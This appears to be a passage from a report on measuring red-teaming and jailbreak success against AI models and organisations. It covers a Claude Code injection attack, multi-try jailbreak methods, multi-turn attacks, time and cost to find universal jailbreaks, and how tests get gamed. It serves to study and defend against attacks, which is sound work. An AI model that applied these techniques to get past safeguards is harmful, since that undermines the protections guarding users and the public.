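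The day after the announcement, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, said that he wanted more independent confirmation. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff* that on 27 August the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that made Claude Code run harmful code. Its three versions succeeded in three, three and four of five runs, or 10 of 15 in total (67%, with an exact 95% interval of 38% to 88% if the runs were independent). The sample is small, but the rate is too high to be plausibly explained by chance if this kind of attack succeeds 4% of the time or less.

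Anthropic closed Rehberger's report, saying the product was working as intended. According to Cornelißen, the company replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security boundary. That boundary has to come from isolating the agent within the operating system and controlling its network access. Anthropic had also written in its announcement that auto mode does not eliminate risk and advised users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

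Both results can be correct because they concern different attacks. The commissioned test included only classic prompt injections, and Willison later agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack was not one. Another 7,000 runs of the same 72 scenarios would therefore not have revealed it.

Anthropic's reply is reasonable as a description of the design, but a customer could easily read "none of the 720" as a claim about security. The announcement's comparison with human reviewers is better support for making auto mode the default. Partway through a coding study, each of 1,053 testers hired by Anthropic received a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Rehberger's result does not contradict that comparison, since a safeguard can be better than an inattentive person and still be defeated.

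### How an exercise differs from a real attack

Rehberger could choose a kind of attack that the commissioned test had left out. The rules of engagement in a full-scope exercise also exclude some attacks, by design, and a good report can show roughly how much each exclusion matters.

Bans on certain techniques lower the success rate wherever a criminal would have used them. The report should list each ban and the point in the attack where it held the testers up. Clymer and colleagues suggest estimating the effect of the banned techniques separately. In their example, the main red team keeps its accounts even when it would have been banned, and a different team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. Experts judge the illegal strategies that no tester may try, and the developer adds the extra time to the main team's hours. The shop already has half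 of such an estimate. Its testers may not bribe anyone, but on day 15 the control team gave them an employee's login, which is about what a bribe would have bought, and four days later they found the secret payment key. The shop still has to estimate how hard it would be to bribe an employee. That estimate would be an opinion, so the report should give it separately from the success rate.

The time limit also lowers the success rate, unless leg-ups make up for it. To show by how much, a report can give the working hours behind each success and how far the testers got with each unfinished objective. Clymer and colleagues draw a curve for each tester, plotting the number of harmful requests answered against time spent. If the curves are still climbing when the exercise ends, more time would probably have brought more successes. A flat curve suggests that the tester had run out of ideas, and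 large differences between testers suggest that a more skilled attacker would do better than the average. But a curve that has stayed at zero is a poor basis for a forecast. In Anthropic's 2025 demonstration, the curve would have stayed at zero for five days before four participants succeeded in the next two days.

Freezing the system's version can make the measured rate higher or lower than the rate for the product in use. During the exercise, the developer cannot repair a weakness after the first success, which raises the rate compared with a product that is updated every day. After the exercise, the result gradually goes out of date, because an update can introduce a weakness and attackers can learn new methods. Trajectory Labs tested the versions that were current on 17 July, four weeks before auto mode became the default. Anthropic notes in its announcement that OpenAI had since updated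 the competing safeguard, which could change the figure for OpenAI's product.

A report should therefore give the exact version, the date and any later changes. Rerunning the recorded attacks on a new version shows whether old weaknesses have returned, but old attacks can have a low success rate even when new ones would work, as CAISI's 11% shows. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer whose red team keeps working after release. The team monitors social media and black markets for new jailbreaks, and the developer has to respond before its estimate of the risk passes a limit it set in advance.

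Leaving a system out of scope lowers the success rate if an attacker could have used it as a route. At the shop, the testers could not touch the payment company's systems, but a thief who broke into them might be able to issue refunds without contacting the agent. Leaving out a safeguard can raise the rate. The Trajectory Labs test did not include the protections that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their browser extensions, so its success rates may be higher than those for the complete products.

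For each excluded system, the report can name the objectives that an attacker might reach through it and say who would have access. The testers can also log every time they stopped because the next step was out of scope. If the shop's testers found a way into the payment company but weren't allowed to use it, and then failed to get a refund any other way, the entry for that objective should mention the route they found. Otherwise, the failed attempt would count as a successful defence.

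## Can success rates be compared between systems or over time?

The insurer's red team reached three of four objectives (75%), and the online shop's reached three of five (60%). These rates alone don't show how much of the 15-point difference comes from the shop being more secure, because the objectives had little in common and the insurer's team had more time. The insurer's exercise had five testers for twelve weeks, or 60 person-weeks, while the shop's had four testers for six weeks, or 24 person-weeks.

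### What two rates must have in common

Chouldechova and colleagues find the same problem in many published comparisons of attack success rates. They treat a rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds, much as an opinion poll estimates the views of a population. That probability depends on the attackers' goals, the criterion for success and the conditions the attackers work under, including their resources, their knowledge of the system and the number of tries they get.

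Two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if the quantities they measure are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its own quantity accurately (measurement validity). If the judge makes different mistakes on different systems, the rates fail the second condition even when they meet the first.

Their example of an incoherent comparison is a medical trial that compares the share of patients alive after two years on a new drug with the share alive after three years on the old one. The new drug will probably look better even if it works no better. A larger trial would not help, since it would only measure the wrong difference more precisely. For the same reason, narrow confidence intervals around two attack success rates don't show that the rates can be compared.

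Using the same test twice doesn't guarantee that the results are comparable. If a developer trains a new version of a model on the questions in a benchmark, the new version will score better on that benchmark without necessarily being safer. Tests also don't have to be identical for their results to be comparable. Someone who measures toxic speech in Canada needs separate tests in English and French, and can compare the results if both tests use the same definition of toxic speech.

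Chouldechova and colleagues also object to comparisons between kinds of harm. Studies often report that a model is more vulnerable on one topic than on another without matching the difficulty of the requests. A model may seem more vulnerable on hate speech than on adult content only because the hate speech requests were harder to handle safely.

### 89% against 31%

Their main case concerns Llama 2 13B Chat, an older Meta model. The example is still relevant because the problem is how the researchers counted. The developers of the Generation Exploitation attack reported a success rate of 89% against this model, compared with 31% for an established attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, and concluded that their own attack was more effective.

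The established attack spent 500 steps searching for text to add to each harmful request. The researchers then judged one reply from the model. Generation Exploitation does not change the request and instead varies the settings that control how random the replies are. It collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the researchers judged that one.

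The 89% is therefore close to a rate of success within 392 attempts, while the 31% is a rate for a single attempt. Given 392 attempts, a request with a 1% chance per try would succeed about 98% of the time. The newer attack may still be better, but these figures can't show it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given the established attack 392 tries too, using text from 392 of its 500 search steps. Other researchers can rarely make this correction afterwards, because it requires a log of every reply.

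The same doubt applies to a large study of 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, which used the 160 supposedly harmful requests discussed earlier. The study gave each jailbreak about 50 tries per request but sent the plain requests, without a jailbreak, only once. On the 7B version of Llama 2, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times with more randomness in the model's sampling, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the original study, the best jailbreak reached 88% and most of the others were below 60%.

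Different judges produced the 83% and the 88%, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, as the researchers acknowledge. Many of the 160 requests were harmless, which inflates both figures. Even so, the result suggests that much of the success of some elaborate jailbreaks may come from the number of tries.

Developers' own documents can also mislead buyers. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a score for robustness to attacks that OpenAI already knew, where higher is better, while Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gave attack success rates, where lower is better. Converting one scale to the other would not make the results comparable, because the attacks were different. Rates for a single model can also vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time when the model operated a screen, but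 that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

### Fifteen models in two different orders

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models for Cisco, which sells network equipment and AI security products. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also ran 6,986 attacks in conversations, where the attacker could respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request, adopting a role or escalating step by step. Newer models have replaced many of the 15. The table shows seven of the results.

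| Model | Success rate, single prompt | Success rate, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

From single prompts to conversations, the attack success rate rose ninefold for GPT-5.4 and fourfold for Gemini 3 Pro but fell for all three Amazon models. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest rate of the 15 models on single prompts and the lowest in conversations, so its ranking for resilience would depend on which test a buyer used.

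A longer conversation cannot by itself make an attacker less successful, because the attacker could always stop after the first message. The falling rates therefore show that the two tests differed in more than length. They used different prompts and techniques, and Cisco had chosen its prompts partly because they were known to succeed. We can't conclude, then, that conversation alone made GPT-5.4 nine times as vulnerable. Conley and Chang don't need that claim for their main conclusion, which is that a company that expects attackers to persist can't rely on a ranking from single prompts.

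The order of models in the lower part of the conversation ranking is also uncertain. Eight models had rates between 7.9% and 16.2%, and each faced about 466 attacks in about 97 conversations. At a rate of 12%, the 95% interval would extend about 3 to 6 percentage points on either side, depending on how similar outcomes were within a conversation.

As the two Grok rows show, turning on reasoning, which lets the model work through a problem before it answers, cut the attack success rate in conversations by about half. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that none of the public benchmarks or model cards the researchers reviewed showed this kind of variation. Two reported rates for "Grok 4.1 Fast" may therefore describe systems with very different resistance. Cisco also tested the models without the filters and instructions that products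 add, and these could change the ranking again.

### Two organisations

Every difficulty in comparing models is greater when the target is an organisation. Under the EU scheme, each bank chooses its own functions and flags, so a bank that sets itself difficult tests may report a higher attack success rate than a bank that has weaker defences but sets easier ones.

The testers differ too. One bank may hire a team that has attacked similar payment systems before, while another hires a team that has to learn how they work. Leg-ups add to these differences. If one control team hands over a login in the third week and another does so in the eighth, their testers have very different amounts of time for the later stages, even if the outer defences were equally strong.

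Even if a supervisor removed all these differences and two firms faced the same five objectives, the counts would be too small for most comparisons. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small sets of results, gives the probability of a gap at least as unlikely as the observed one if both firms were equally secure. With five independent objectives each, that probability is below 5% only if the results differ by at least four objectives, such as 4 of 5 against 0 of 5. A gap of 4 against 1 would occur too often by chance to meet that threshold.

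The Canadian example suggests a more modest approach. A supervisor could give every bank one flag with the same wording, such as redirecting a test payment to an account the testers control, and let each red team find its own way there. Success would then mean the same thing at every bank even though the procedures differed. If the supervisor also gave each team the same amount of time and help, it could report at how many banks the testers captured the flag.

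### One system, a year apart

A single organisation that repeats its exercise avoids some of these problems, since its business and many of its systems stay the same. But the first exercise affects the second, because the testers learn how the target works and the defenders repair what the testers found. Meanwhile, the organisation updates its AI model, and attackers acquire better tools.

If the online shop runs a second exercise after a year, its rate could move in either direction for good or bad reasons.

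| | Security improved | Security got worse |
|---|---|---|
| The rate falls | The shop cut the agent's permissions, so the testers could not obtain a refund. | A weaker team missed a flaw that a software update had introduced. |
| The rate rises | The testers returned with notes on the network and better tools, which outweighed the repairs. | The shop switched to a model that gives in to persuasion more easily. |

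Opposite changes can also cancel out. Suppose that, from one year to the next, repairs cut the testers' chance of getting into the shop's network from 50% to 25%. Because the testers already know where everything is, their chance of reaching the secret key from inside rises from 40% to 80%. Their overall chance is 20% in both years, so the success rate doesn't show that the outer defences improved.

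Tests of AI models can separate some of these causes, because a program can attack several versions in the same way. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Google's open Gemma models with a program that evolves varied attacks. The success rate was 21% for Gemma 1, 19% for Gemma 2, 34% for Gemma 3 and 12% for Gemma 4. Security seems to have worsened with the third generation and recovered with the fourth. All three runs on Gemma 3 gave higher rates than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but Mitra calls the pattern directional because three runs per model are too few to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

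Mitra also replayed each collection of attacks on the other generations. The attacks evolved against Gemma 3 succeeded only 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, about a fifth of the rate for attacks evolved against Gemma 4 itself. A developer who tested Gemma 4 only with those older attacks would have greatly overstated the improvement. Newer attacks also did badly on Gemma 1, where those evolved against the three later generations succeeded between 4.7% and 7.9% of the time, compared with 21% for attacks evolved against Gemma 1 itself. A low rate for replayed attacks may therefore mean only that the attacks were made for a different model.

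A change in the definition of success can look like a change in security. The first version of Mitra's study counted every reply that was not a refusal and reported rates between 34% and 69%. The second version also required the reply to be harmful, and the rates for the same models fell to between 12% and 34%. The four model generations ranked in the same order under both definitions, which makes the ranking more credible than any of the individual rates.

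*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared three Anthropic models using the same 7,826 harmful requests and two automated attack methods. The success rate was 5.8% for Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for its successor, Fable 5.1. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the update from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 roughly tripled the success rate.

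Differences in reply rates and between attack methods complicate that reading. Fable 5 replied to only 56% of the attacks and Fable 5.1 to 76%, and an attack can't succeed without a reply. One method is a search, in which an attacking model keeps revising a request after each failure. Among the attacks that drew a reply, this method succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, a much smaller gap than across all attacks. The gap remained large for the other method, which sends one persuasive message and succeeded 0.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

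Franco also used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which he tested some months after the other two. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised all the success rates, but the rate for search attacks on child-safety requests fell by almost half. This argument is reasonable but not decisive. A single persuasive message has to work the first time, so its success may depend more than a search's does on how well the attacking model writes. Franco acknowledges that rerunning the attacks on Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question, and that nobody has done it.

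### When the rate becomes a target

Managers whose bonuses depend on a low success rate, or a supplier whose contract does, can lower the rate without improving security. The shop's managers could replace the two objectives that outsiders reached with ones that require access to the internal network, and stop providing an employee's login on day 15. They could cut the limit from 200 attempts to 10, giving an unreliable attack far fewer chances to work. They could also hire a cheaper, less experienced red team. Each decision would look defensible on its own, but together they might lower the rate from 60% to zero.

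The best-documented cases of distorted tests come from physical security. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by the US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, describes a June 2003 test at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which makes nuclear weapons components and stores enriched uranium. The site's guards defended it against four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would clearly lose two, which would have given the attackers a success rate of 50%. The guards won all four, which made the site manager suspicious.

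The inspectors found that two of the guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had influenced them, and the simulations may have underestimated the guards. The inspectors still concluded that the results were tainted and that nobody should rely on them.

The inspectors then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would target, replaced scheduled guards with better-prepared ones and kept extra guards on standby. They also said guards had disabled the sensors that registered simulated hits, for example by putting the batteries in backwards. The inspectors found the accounts credible but had no documents to support them, and two employees of the security contractor denied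 passing on secret information. The contractor had helped plan the tests that its own guards took part in, and the department assessed the contractor's performance when setting its fee.

After a real security breach at Y-12 in July 2012, the Department of Energy sent inspectors to examine the site's guards. The department's Office of Inspector General later confirmed that someone had given the guards the inspectors' knowledge test, with the answers, before they took it.

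Tests can also overstate how well defenders perform, even without proof that anyone intended it. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses role players to carry banned items through airport checkpoints. In *Aviation Security*, Grover (2016) testified to the Senate for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the TSA had hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports where local TSA staff had run them. Screeners did worse when the contractor ran the tests, so the earlier results had probably overstated their performance. The TSA suspected that local tests were not staying secret, but it had not yet established the cause. After it briefed local managers and extended the contractor's work, partial results showed a smaller gap between the local and contractor tests.

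A follow-up audit by the GAO in 2019 also found that the TSA office responsible for the local tests chose its scenarios largely by professional judgement instead of using the agency's risk assessment. The office therefore had limited assurance that it was testing for the most likely threats.

The EU scheme makes some of this manipulation harder, because a bank needs outside approval for its scope and for any change in the flags. The scheme's certificate also leaves out the number of flags captured, so a bank gains little publicly from a low count. If a supervisor ranked banks by attack success rate, they would have a reason to choose flags that testers were unlikely to reach.

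### What a repeated test can support

None of this makes every comparison worthless. A company that has spent a year repairing its defences reasonably wants to know whether the repairs worked, and a second exercise is better evidence than the opinion of the people who made them. For a change in the rate to support a claim about security, these conditions need to hold:

- The objectives, their wording and the evidence required stay the same. Any new objectives have their own count.
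- The time limit, the rules, the number of attempts and the dates of any leg-ups stay the same.
- The testers are equally skilled and have the same tools and the same knowledge of the target.
- The testers spend time on new attacks as well as repeating the old ones, and record the two kinds of result separately.
- The judge's error rates are similar for both versions of the system.

If these conditions hold, the shop can make a narrow claim, for example that the same team, starting as ordinary customers, reached fewer of these five objectives in 30 days than it did a year earlier. With only five objectives, even that would be weak evidence of a lasting change. The claim would not cover other attackers or objectives, or show that the shop is safer than the insurer.

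Keeping the testers comparable is the hardest condition to meet, because a returning team already knows the network and a new team brings different skills. With an AI agent, the operator can keep a copy of last year's version and have the testers attack the old and new versions in the same weeks, in random order and without knowing which is which. Better tools and greater experience would then help them equally against both. Nobody can do this for a whole organisation, because last year's staff, passwords and software are no longer there to attack.

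A fixed benchmark can be used to compare models. Schneier on Security reports that, on the benchmark in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. These figures compare the models' resistance to this set of attacks, although the gap between 2.0% and 2.6% may be due to chance.

The right rate to compare depends on the decision being made. VentureBeat reports that without safeguards, the per-attempt success rate against Anthropic's browser agent fell from 50.7% with Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% with Opus 4.8. Someone studying how the models themselves improved needs those two figures. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5%, which is more relevant to a customer of the finished product.

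The shop would also need many more attempts than its limit of 200 to detect a modest improvement in its agent. It would need roughly 600 independent attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the per-attempt attack success rate from 5% to 2%.

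## What should be reported beside the rate, and what decisions can it support?

The online shop's managers can use the control team's existing logs instead of paying for hundreds of extra attempts. Logged facts such as how long the testers worked on each objective and when the blue team noticed them matter more for deciding what to do next than whether the rate was 60% or 40%.

### Hours to the first success

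Testers can reach a 100% success rate in ten minutes or in a month. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) therefore also records how long its experts take to break AI models' safeguards. Its red team looks for universal jailbreaks, each of which gets answers to many forbidden requests.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert seeking help with biological misuse needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. The later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so counting only which systems it broke would give a rate of 100% throughout and hide the improvement.

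Progress was uneven because developers had concentrated on a few kinds of misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's red team lead says his team needs about five hours for a well-defended kind of request but about ten minutes for others. The time also varies between companies, from 30 minutes to five hours. Open-weight models are especially hard to defend, partly because the developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Using data from the 2025 agent contest, UK AISI found that scores on a standard test of ability explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance between models.

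The figures for 2026 mostly concern hacking. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 states that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the methods it learned of, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. The six-hour result for hacking tips and the seven-hour result for biological misuse cover different topics, so they don't show that progress has stopped.

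The institute's record may also have gaps. In October 2026, The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentioned reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was finished. The British AI minister said the institute was now testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

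The number of hours testers need depends on the access and information they are given. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse and versions of its models without certain guardrails. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations and have some protections switched off to test the others separately. An outside attacker would have none of this, and UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts.

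Automated tools reduce the hours experts spend searching for attacks but increase the computing used, so a report should give both. In February 2026, for example, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red teaming of GPT-6 Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. That estimate covers only the model under attack, not the models that wrote the attacks.

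### What an attack costs

A price can combine skilled work and computing in one number. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research non-profit FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates the cost of jailbreaking four models. FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into parts, wrote software that recombines the parts, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They then estimated what an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

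For xAI's Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that worked in every field cost an estimated $58, and one for hacking alone cost an estimated $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than about $14,000.

The search stopped at 14,000 dollars, so the true price could be 15,000 or a million. The figure also assumes an attacker who relies on the software and adds little skill. For some models, an expert who learned from the results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The British institute's experts broke GPT-5.6 within hours in some rounds, when they had special access and OpenAI had not yet blocked their methods. This doesn't contradict the leaderboard, but it means that 14,000 dollars is not a minimum price for a skilled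 attacker.

Costs also change with the attacker's tools. In December 2026, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* described a simulated company network that UK AISI had spent five months building and expected to remain unbroken throughout the year. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its public guardrails broke it in all 12 attempts. The median run took about 15 hours and cost 168 dollars. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, also succeeded in every run it finished, but more slowly and at greater cost. The two models' success rates are practically the same, so they differ only in time and cost.

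Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. A company that was reassured in 2025 because an attack took its red team weeks should therefore ask how long the same attack would take with current AI tools.

### An effort curve for the online shop

When an exercise has several objectives, the control team can plot the share that testers had reached after a given number of days. Unfinished objectives are again hard to handle, because counting them as failures treats six days of work on the fine-tuned model as if the testers had spent the whole exercise on it.

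Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a trial early, and they commonly use the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each patient for as long as the researchers could observe them. For the shop, this means counting each objective for as long as the testers worked on it without help or interference. Each time the testers reach an objective, the control team divides 1 by the number of objectives still under observation at that moment.

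Suppose the testers pursued the first four objectives from day 1 and the fifth from day 25. They reached the customer record after 4 days and the refund after 11. Observation of the other three ended for different reasons.

| Days of work | Objectives still under observation | What happened | Estimated share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | The testers read the customer record. | 20% |
| 6 | 4 | Time ran out on the fine-tuned model. | 20% |
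| 11 | 3 | The testers obtained the refund. | 47% |
| 15 | 2 | The control team handed over a login, which led to the secret key. | 47% |
| 22 | 1 | The blue team stopped the attack on the help documents. | 47% |

The calculation needs only the two successes:

Share not yet reached after 11 days = (1 − 1/5) × (1 − 1/3) = 53%

Estimated share reached = 100% − 53% = 47%

The raw unaided rate is 2 of 5, or 40%. It is lower than the 47% estimate because it treats the fine-tuned model as having withstood 11 days of attack, when the testers had spent only six days on it. The login from day 15 also helped the testers with the help documents, so a stricter count would end that observation on day 15 too. This would not change the estimate, since the testers had no unaided successes after day 11.

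The 47% is this team's result on these objectives and does not predict the next exercise. The managers chose the five objectives, but even if they were a random sample, a standard approximate 95% interval would run from about 14% to 93%. A forecast would need many objectives from a defined pool, such as a long list of forbidden requests to a model. Days are also a rough unit of effort when four people divide their time between four objectives. Hours per objective would be better, if the testers log them.

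The method assumes that the reason an observation ended is unrelated to how soon the testers would have succeeded. The late start on the fine-tuned model nearly meets this condition, unless the testers put it off because it looked hard. The login does not meet it, because the control team helps testers only when they are stuck. Leaving out the objectives where they were stuck probably makes the curve too high.

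Detection is even less neutral, because stopping the testers is the blue team's job. Suppose the blue team had stopped the attack on the help documents on day 8 instead of day 22. Only two objectives would then have been under observation on day 11, and the estimated share of objectives reached would have risen from 47% to 60%, making the shop's result look worse even though its defenders had done better.

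The control team can avoid this by counting "stopped by defenders" as a separate outcome, which statisticians call a competing event. In the day-8 example, the estimates after 11 days would be 47% reached, 27% stopped and 27% still open (rounded). The managers can then see what the blue team contributed.

### How far the testers got and who noticed them

For each missed objective, a report should give the furthest stage the testers reached. When CISA attacked an infrastructure operator in 2022, its success rate was 0%. An entry such as "one step from the target" instead of "not reached" would have been a warning.

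Times are the usual measure of the defenders' performance. Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact* describes three that the software company's red team records during exercises. To apply them to the shop, suppose the testers opened the file with the secret key on day 19, which should have set off an alarm, and installed a hidden access point on a server on day 20.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Online shop |
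|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | The testers do something that should trigger an alert. | An alert reaches the people who respond. | 3 days (day 19 to day 22) |
| Time to containment | The alert appears. | The testers can no longer act. | Less than a day for the employee's account |
| Time to eviction | The testers install their first lasting means of access. | The defenders have removed every one. | More than 10 days, and unfinished on day 30 |

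The testers still had another way in after the employee's account was locked on day 22. Without the eviction time, the response would look quick and complete. Adobe considers these times more useful than the number of exercises or weaknesses found, because neither number shows whether the company is getting better at stopping attackers.

Average times can make defenders look better than they are, because they include only the actions the defenders detected. CISA's testers took 13 conspicuous actions, and the operator's defenders missed ten. If the defenders responded to the other three within an hour, their mean time to respond would look excellent. A report should therefore give the share of actions detected next to the times.

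Lang warns that a blue team can also overstate its performance by noticing one step and arguing that it would have stopped the attack there, so the rest doesn't count. He wants to see detections at several points along the path, with few false alarms. He also asks whether the testers used advanced techniques or only widely available tools, since quickly detecting a well-known tool is no evidence that the company would notice anything subtler.

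Adobe rates the difficulty of each stage of an attack from 1 to 5, based on the weakness exploited and the tools, skill and time required. Getting in through a simple, publicly known flaw might score 1, and getting in through a complex, previously unknown one would score 5. If the testers reach the same objective two years running, but the attack is rated 2 the first year and 4 the next, the defences have probably improved even though the success rate is unchanged. The red team itself assigns the ratings, so a company that relies on them should keep the criteria fixed from year to year.

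### How serious each success is

The success rate gives every success the same weight. At the shop, a wrongful 50-euro refund counts as much as the theft of the payment account key.

For conventional software, security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to rate how serious a flaw is. Jailbreaks have no agreed equivalent. In 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of one for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It adds up scores on four points:

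- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available
- how many different hacking tasks it works for
- how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

The total score sets a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets level 0, whatever its other scores.

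The same jailbreak can therefore be more severe at one time than another. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it. Scoring this way makes sense for judging how much harm one jailbreak adds, but it could excuse a developer whose competitors are careless, since help that anyone can get from a weaker model counts as no gain.

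OpenAI also screens jailbreaks for severity, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It first checks how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks, then whether the model is still competent while jailbroken. A plain success rate would include jailbreaks that confuse a model so much that its help is worthless. Four private red team companies tested GPT-6 Astra and found no jailbreak that met these criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing attack software, and the company added protections against them. The outside companies' result therefore does not prove that such jailbreaks did not exist.

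### What financial supervisors do with the results

EU supervisors don't use a success rate to grade a bank. The attestation that a firm receives after its test is evidence that a proper test took place, and it contains no score. The European Commission requires it to state which suppliers took part, whether the firm used its own staff as testers and which documents the authority examined. It also names any function in scope that the testers did not test.

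The decisions come afterwards. Once the authority has accepted the two teams' reports, the firm has eight weeks to submit a remediation plan. For every finding, the plan must contain:

- a description of the shortcoming and an analysis of its root cause
- the proposed repairs, their priority and when the firm expects to finish them
- the staff or departments responsible
- the risks of not making the repairs and, where relevant, of making them

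This plan goes to the firm's regular supervisor as well as the testing authority. The European Commission expects the officials who followed the test to help the supervisors interpret the findings. However, it strongly encourages authorities not to let those officials supervise the firm during the test, partly so that the firm can treat the test as a chance to learn.

The root cause matters because a firm can lower the success rate in its next exercise without fixing that cause. The shop could block the exact message that obtained the refund, and testers who sent it again would fail. But if the cause is that the agent can issue refunds without any program checking the order against the returns policy, a new message will soon work.

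The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) similarly reports that quick fixes at British financial firms often leave the underlying weakness in place, such as a poor inventory of systems or too little oversight of suppliers. The Bank recommends planning repairs around how much risk they remove, and checking afterwards that they work in practice. A success rate is useful for this check. If the input that obtained the refund worked in 5 of 20 repeats before the repair and in none of 20 afterwards, the repair has probably helped, though the second result is still compatible with a success rate of up to 14%. Testers who know about the repair should then look for a way around it.

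### How developers and governments decide about AI models

AI developers quote success rates when they release a model. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model had refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card gives 95% intervals of roughly 88% to 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 54% to 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so chance alone can't explain the gap. But attacking models wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage. The tests also left out the filters used in the finished product.

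The system card also reports how GPT-6 Astra holds up as an attacker gets more attempts, and counts a defence as successful only if it resists all of them. OpenAI prepared an internal report on the safeguards, with details it won't publish because they could help attackers. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on that report, and the company's leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and that it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. A success rate alone isn't enough to judge whether a model meets that standard.

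A single successful attack can matter more than any success rate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after its release on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

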